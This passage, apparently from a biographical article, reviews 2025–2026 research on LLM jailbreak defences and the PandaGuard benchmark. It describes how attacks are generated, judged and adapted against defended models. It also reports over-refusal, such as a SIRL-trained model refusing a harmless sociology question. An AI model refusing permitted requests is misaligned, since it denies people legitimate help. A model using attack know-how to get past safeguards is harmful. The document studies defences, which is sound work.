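The most informative outside test of Jailbreak Antidote is in *AdaSteer* (Weixiang Zhao, Guo and colleagues, 2025), a paper that proposes a competing method. It compared several defences on three models, using seven attacks. (Weixiang Zhao, of the Harbin Institute of Technology, is not Zhao Dongcheng.) Jailbreak Antidote raised the average defence success rate from 38.1% to 76.6% on Llama-3.1-8B and from 41.4% to 69.6% on Qwen2.5-7B. On Gemma-2-9B it raised the rate only from 30.3% to 41.6%, and had no effect on three of the seven attacks.

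The Llama result is close to the 78.0% in the original paper, while the Gemma result is far below the original 78.1%. This suggests that the method depends heavily on the model and on the choice of α, though it is not a failed replication, because the two studies used different attacks and judges. The usefulness scores were 45.9, 42.9 and 47.3, all below 50, the score that would mean no loss. AdaSteer also tested the models on harmless questions that sound dangerous, which are a better test of excessive refusal than ordinary requests. Jailbreak Antidote reduced the share of these questions that each model answered by about three percentage points.

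AdaSteer scored between 85.9% and 91.9% against the attacks. Its developers had an obvious interest in that result, and they tuned their method on a small set of jailbreaks, whereas Jailbreak Antidote uses none to find its direction. Their main criticism, that a fixed α is too weak for some attacks and unnecessary for harmless prompts, is still reasonable. AdaSteer therefore sets the strength separately for each prompt.

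In *AlphaSteer*, Sheng, Shen and colleagues (2025) similarly object that Jailbreak Antidote and methods like it apply the same push to every prompt. They replace the fixed direction with a matrix, trained so that the push is close to zero for harmless prompts and points towards refusal for malicious ones. The two critiques are not fully independent, because Weixiang Zhao and two other researchers co-wrote both papers. The three-point loss in the AdaSteer tests suggests that the problem is real but modest, at least at the α used there.

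Researchers still use Jailbreak Antidote for comparison. *TERM*, a November 2026 paper on another defence, includes it among five methods that work by changing a model's hidden states.

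## Testing defences and training models to refuse, 2025 to 2026

Jailbreak Antidote did much worse on one model in a rival team's tests than in its developers' tests. It is hard to tell why, because the two teams used different attacks and judges. A common test system would make such scores easier to compare. In May 2025 the Beijing-AISI team released one called PandaGuard, with Guobin Shen and Zhao as joint first authors.

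### PandaGuard

*PandaGuard* (Shen, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) divides a jailbreak test into separate modules. An attacker disguises a harmful request, a defender may change the prompt or filter the answer, the target model responds, and a judge decides whether the answer is harmful. A researcher can change one module and keep the others fixed, for example to try several defences against the same attack on the same model.

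The software contains 19 attacks, including one of the team's own, and 12 defences, including Jailbreak Antidote. The main tests covered 49 models and nine of the defences. They used the 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench and about 3 billion tokens. On the lab's website, Zhao also gives 12 defences but only 15 attacks and "30+" models, probably because the page describes an earlier version.

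With no added defence, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 blocked more than 97% of the attempts, while DeepSeek-R1 and the small Qwen3-1.7B blocked fewer than 80%. Newer models weren't reliably safer, and some Qwen3 models did worse than the older Qwen2.5. Adding a defence typically stopped a third to a half of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded.

The scores probably overstate how safe the models were. Where an attack needed a language model to write its prompts, the team used Llama-3.1-8B and then tried those prompts on every target. That makes the comparison fairer, but a determined attacker would tailor the prompts to GPT-4o or Claude.

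The models are also old. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026), a Huawei study, covers 32 more recent open models and 56 jailbreak techniques. Its three safest models all reason at length before answering. DeepSeek-R1 also does this but was among the weaker models in PandaGuard, so reasoning alone can't explain why those three were safer.

### What defences cost, and how judges disagree

No defence in PandaGuard was best on every measure. SmoothLLM, which runs several altered copies of a prompt, used up to five times as many tokens as an undefended model. Some defences reduced the quality of ordinary answers by up to 25%. A filter that blocks oddly worded prompts had little effect on quality but gave less protection. Shen and colleagues considered paraphrasing a practical compromise. In this defence, a language model rewords the prompt before the target model receives it.

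A later study, *When LLM Defenses Backfire* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), reached nearly the opposite conclusion about paraphrasing. It tested 11 defences on six models and found paraphrasing the least reliable. With paraphrasing, Llama-3.1-8B answered 31.5% of unsafe questions, up from 7.5%. The two results are compatible because this study used plain unsafe questions, while PandaGuard used disguised ones. Rewording can break a disguise, but it can also make a plainly dangerous question sound milder. Both studies found that SmoothLLM requires a lot of computation.

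PandaGuard's results also depend on the judge. Three of its four judges are language models, which score each answer, and only a 10 out of 10 counts as a successful jailbreak, as in the *Jailbreak Antidote* tests. The fourth is a rule that counts an answer as a refusal if it begins with one of a few dozen phrases, such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot", and as a jailbreak otherwise. The rule counted far more answers as jailbreaks than the language models did.

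Shen and colleagues measured the agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two judges agree no more often than chance and 1 when they always agree. Between the rule and the language models, it was only 0.071 to 0.126. For example, if the rule flagged 400 of 1,000 answers as jailbreaks and a language model flagged 40, all of them among the 400, they would agree on 640 answers. Chance alone would give 592, so kappa would be (640 − 592) / (1,000 − 592), or about 0.12. Kappa can therefore be this low even when the rule catches everything the language model catches, as long as it also flags many harmless answers.

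The language models' judgments agreed moderately well but differed on borderline cases, especially in categories such as hacking and economic harm. The team planned to add human judges. Without them, it is difficult to tell which model's judgments are right.

### How Safety Instincts works

PandaGuard tests defences that developers add to a finished model, while *Safety Instincts* changes the model itself. The team posted *Safety Instincts* in October 2025 and presented it at the ICLR conference in 2026. Guobin Shen is the first of its six authors and Zhao is the second.

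Safety training usually needs a source of judgement from outside the model. People write good refusals for it to imitate, or choose the better of two answers, or a second model scores its answers. Shen and colleagues wanted to replace all of these with entropy, a measure of how uncertain the model is about its next token:

H = −Σ p log p

The sum covers every possible next token, and p is the probability that the model gives to each. If the model gives two tokens 50% each, H is about 0.69. If it gives one 90% and the other 10%, H falls to about 0.33. The entropy of an answer is the average of H over all its tokens.

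Shen and colleagues compared refusals with harmful answers in 1,000 jailbreak attempts. For Llama-3.1-8B, the average entropy was 0.477 for refusals and 1.161 for harmful answers. The gap was smaller in the other three models they tested, Llama-3.2-3B and two sizes of Qwen2.5, but refusals still had lower average entropy. Phrases such as "I cannot" had the lowest entropy, and phrases such as "Sure" or "Here" had the highest.

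They attribute the gap to the model's earlier training. A model trained on thousands of refusals refuses in a few familiar ways, whereas a jailbreak pushes it into unfamiliar text that conflicts with that training.

The two groups still overlap considerably. If the entropies followed bell curves of equal width, the reported effect sizes would mean that a random harmful answer has higher entropy than a random refusal about 76% of the time for Llama-3.1-8B and 66% for Llama-3.2-3B. Entropy is a useful clue to whether an answer is a refusal, but it is unreliable for any single answer.

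The training method, Safety Instincts Reinforcement Learning (SIRL), makes negative entropy the reward. The model writes four answers to each prompt, and the program calculates an "advantage" for each one:

advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group

Suppose the four entropies are 0.5, 0.6, 1.1 and 1.2. The rewards are −0.5, −0.6, −1.1 and −1.2, with an average of −0.85 and a standard deviation of about 0.304. The advantages are about 1.15, 0.82, −0.82 and −1.15, so training makes the first two answers more likely and the last two less likely. If those first two, more confident answers are refusals, the model learns to refuse more often. A separate penalty limits how far the model drifts from its original behaviour.

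Comparing answers only within a group avoids the need for a general threshold for low entropy. Such a threshold would be hard to set, since refusals average 0.911 in the smaller Qwen model and harmful answers average 1.016 in the larger one. But dividing by the standard deviation magnifies trivial differences. Entropies of 0.50, 0.51, 0.56 and 0.57 would give exactly the same advantages as in the example, even if all four answers were refusals or all four were harmful.

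Shen and colleagues took the prompts, but not the answers or labels, from PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset built for safety training. They report using 15,000 prompts in the abstract but the first 20,000 samples in an appendix. The smaller figure probably counts the prompts the model saw before training stopped, since they report results after 30 steps with a batch size of 512, or 15,360 prompts.

### Results against rival training methods

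The tests used PandaGuard to apply 20 attacks to the 100 JailbreakBench requests. The table gives the results for Llama-3.1-8B as percentages. The conversation score compares the trained model's answers with the original model's, and 50 again means no change.

| Training | Defence success | Reasoning (BBH) | Mathematics (MATH-500) | Programming (HumanEval) | Conversation (AlpacaEval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
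| None added | 84.3 | 70.9 | 49.0 | 59.1 | 50.0 |
| Imitating written safe answers (SFT) | 88.3 | 64.5 | 44.6 | 47.0 | 19.1 |
| Learning from pairs of answers (DPO) | 98.2 | 68.3 | 46.4 | 56.1 | 31.7 |
| Learning from a second model's scores (RLHF) | 87.8 | 71.1 | 49.8 | 59.8 | 52.4 |
| SIRL | 99.1 | 71.3 | 51.2 | 61.0 | 51.9 |

The defence success rate rose to 100% on Llama-3.2-3B, 98.7% on the smaller Qwen model and 99.9% on the larger one. On Llama-3.1-8B, SIRL's lead over DPO is only 0.9 points, or about 18 of 2,000 attempts. The stronger argument for SIRL is that it matched DPO without labels and without DPO's large loss in conversation. SIRL still had a small loss on both Qwen models, where its conversation score fell slightly below 50.

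The comparison with SFT is less convincing because the SFT baseline was probably set up badly. On Llama-3.2-3B, training the model to imitate safe answers lowered defence success from 95.6% to 86.1% and more than halved the mathematics score. A better-tuned version would have been harder to beat.

Control experiments give better evidence that entropy matters. Random rewards left Llama-3.1-8B's defence success almost unchanged, at 85.2%. Rewarding high entropy instead of low entropy reduced it to 72.1% and made the model worse at mathematics and programming. So the gain did not come merely from more training on these prompts.

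The scores also depend less on the choice of judge than PandaGuard might suggest. The phrase-matching rule should favour SIRL, which trains a model towards stock refusals, but two language-model judges also ranked it first. The absolute scores aren't comparable between papers. Llama-3.1-8B without a defence blocked 63.1% of attacks in the *Jailbreak Antidote* tests and 84.3% in the *Safety Instincts* tests, although *Safety Instincts* set a stricter standard, counting an answer as blocked only if it scored below 5 out of 10.

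Most of the attack prompts had again been written for Llama-3.1-8B, so Shen and colleagues added a harder test with three automated attacks that could adapt to the trained model. The Llama models blocked every attempt by two of them, GCG and RandomSearch, but the Qwen models blocked only 71% to 89% of the RandomSearch attempts, well below their near-perfect averages in the main test. The low end of that range also falls below the minimum of 89% that Shen and colleagues claim in the preprint's abstract against methods that include "adaptive attacks". They changed the phrase to "automated attacks" in the abstract on the ICLR website.

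### Can alignment come from within?

These results lead Shen and colleagues to the broad conclusion that "effective alignment can emerge from within" a model. They present SIRL as a step towards safety methods that work "without extensive human oversight". In the introduction they say, more modestly, that such methods might scale to more capable models without a proportional increase in oversight.

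The modest version has some support, since SIRL needed no new labels. But the confidence that SIRL strengthens came from earlier human supervision. Meta and Alibaba had already trained all four models to refuse harmful requests, and each model blocked at least 82.8% of the attacks before SIRL. The prompts also came from a safety dataset that people had collected.

Shen and colleagues accept the first point and describe SIRL as a method for models that are already aligned. They respond to the charge that it only reinforces what a model knows by arguing that this may be a strength in safety, because a model should have firm and consistent habits about dangerous requests. They say it would be a weakness in mathematics, where the aim is to solve new problems.

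That is a fair defence of SIRL as a finishing step for a well-trained model, but not for a model that tends to comply with harmful requests. If all four of a model's answers comply, SIRL rewards the most confident one. According to *Finding and Reactivating Post-Trained LLMs' Hidden Safety Mechanisms*, a NeurIPS 2025 paper, training a model to reason can mask its original safety mechanisms and make it more harmful. Shen and colleagues did not test SIRL on a model damaged in this way, which would have been the most interesting test of their broader claim.

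A second problem is that low entropy may indicate a familiar phrase rather than a safe decision. In *Residual Stream Analysis of Overfitting And Structural Disruptions*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues found that safety training data is much more repetitive than general training data because it pairs unsafe prompts with standard refusals. They measured the variety of words in the data, not a model's uncertainty, but the finding fits Shen and colleagues' explanation of the gap. Liu and colleagues also found that training on such data often leads models to refuse harmless requests. Rewarding low entropy could have a similar effect.

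Shen and colleagues saw signs of this. As training went on, the models' mathematics scores first rose and then fell, because the models became more cautious and sometimes refused harmless questions. With a weaker penalty for drifting from the original model, defence success reached 99.7%, but the reasoning score dropped by 5.6 points. Their remedy is to stop training early, after 20 to 30 steps, or to strengthen the penalty. Both options still need an external check, because finding the right setting requires testing the model on problems with known answers.

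They did not run a dedicated test of over-refusal, such as XSTest, which consists partly of harmless questions that sound dangerous. Good scores in mathematics and programming are weak evidence of how a model handles such questions. In one of their examples of a successful defence, the original model gives a very general account, for a sociology paper, of how parents bribe university officials, and the SIRL model refuses, though many readers would find the original answer harmless.

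Other safety training methods share this problem with SIRL. Kim and Kumar (2026), in *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards*, write that safety training often makes models refuse harmless prompts more frequently, and that teaching them to reason before answering reduces the problem but doesn't remove it.

No independent replication of SIRL is known, but another group has pursued a similar idea. In *Adaptive and Explicit safe*, Miao, Li and colleagues (2026) observed that reasoning models can recognise a risk when given the original question again with their own reasoning. Their method starts with supervised training to elicit that ability, so it relies less on the model's own signals than SIRL does.

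Zhao has also worked on the opposite approach, in which people supply the standard. Hugging Face, a website for sharing models and papers, lists Zhao as an author of a June 2025 paper that presents a large collection of Chinese value rules for aligning language models. *Safety Instincts* therefore isn't necessarily the settled view of everyone who wrote it.

### A safety paper with a spiking neuron, 2026

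The only new safety paper from 2026 known to have Zhao as an author is the single-neuron paper from February, by Sicheng Shen and colleagues. Zhao is eighth of its ten authors, four of whom worked at Ant Group, a Chinese financial technology company. Its approach falls between relying on a model's internal signals and controlling the model from outside. Sicheng Shen and colleagues write that methods based only on a model's self-reflection depend on "unreliable and highly model-specific safety awareness". They mean methods that ask a model to check itself, not SIRL, but their assessment is still more cautious than the one in *Safety Instincts* four months earlier. Guobin Shen, Zhao and Zeng co-wrote both papers.

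Their method pairs the model with a small "safety expert" from the same family, with about a billion parameters. Both models calculate probabilities for the next token, p_b for the main model and p_e for the expert. The program measures their disagreement as

I = ½ Σ |p_b − p_e|

which is 0 if they agree completely and 1 if they have nothing in common. It feeds this number into a single leaky integrate-and-fire unit, the same kind that Zhao had used in spiking networks. The unit's charge, v, changes at each token:

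v ← (1 − 1/τ)·v + I

With τ at 2 and a threshold of 1, a steady disagreement of 0.8 brings the charge to 0.8 and then to 1.2, so the unit fires at the second token, while one of 0.4 never brings the charge above 0.8. The unit therefore fires on large or lasting differences between the models but not on small ones.

When the unit fires, the program mixes the two sets of probabilities:

new probability = p_b + α(p_e − p_b)

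If the main model gives "Sure" a probability of 0.8 and the expert gives it 0.1, then α = 0.9 reduces it to 0.17, while α = 0.1 only reduces it to 0.73. The program sets α to one of these two values before the answer begins. The main model scores the prompt from 0 to 10 on severity, how easily someone could act on the answer, signs of evasion and whether it targets anyone. The program combines these scores into one number and uses the higher α if that number is above 5.

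Developers need to train only the smallest model in a family and can use it to guard the larger ones. Jailbreak Antidote, by contrast, needs a new safety direction for every model, and Sicheng Shen and colleagues list it among methods that often transfer poorly between models. They also tested for over-refusal, using XSTest and the similar FalseReject set. Their method beat the rival defences in most combinations of model and attack. It had little room to improve Qwen3-8B, which already blocked nearly everything in several of the tests.

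The method still depends on how the main model rates the danger of a prompt. A model with weak safety training might rate it too low, and with α at 0.1 the expert would then have almost no influence, however often the neuron fired. The expert also has to run at every token, whether or not the neuron fires, so the neuron does more to limit interference with the answer than to reduce computation.

Zhao also worked on language-model topics other than safety in 2026. A paper from May, which *RLCSD* (2026) cites, covers self-distillation, a way for a model to learn from its own outputs. Guobin Shen is the first author and Zhao the sixth of seven. Zeng is not an author, which is unusual for Zhao's papers.

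### The alignment projects

Zhao's two funded safety projects coincided with this research. Zhao led the one-year project on alignment mechanisms but does not name the company that paid for it. The company could be Ant Group, whose staff co-wrote the single-neuron paper during the project, but nothing else connects Ant with the project.

Zhao participated in the superalignment project but did not lead it. The project began in September 2024, the same month the city set up Beijing-AISI. Its full title includes "external supervision" and "internal mechanisms" as routes to alignment, along with demonstration applications. *Safety Instincts* belongs to the internal route, while the single-neuron method combines the two. Both projects have passed their planned end dates, and Zhao has listed no later project on AI safety.
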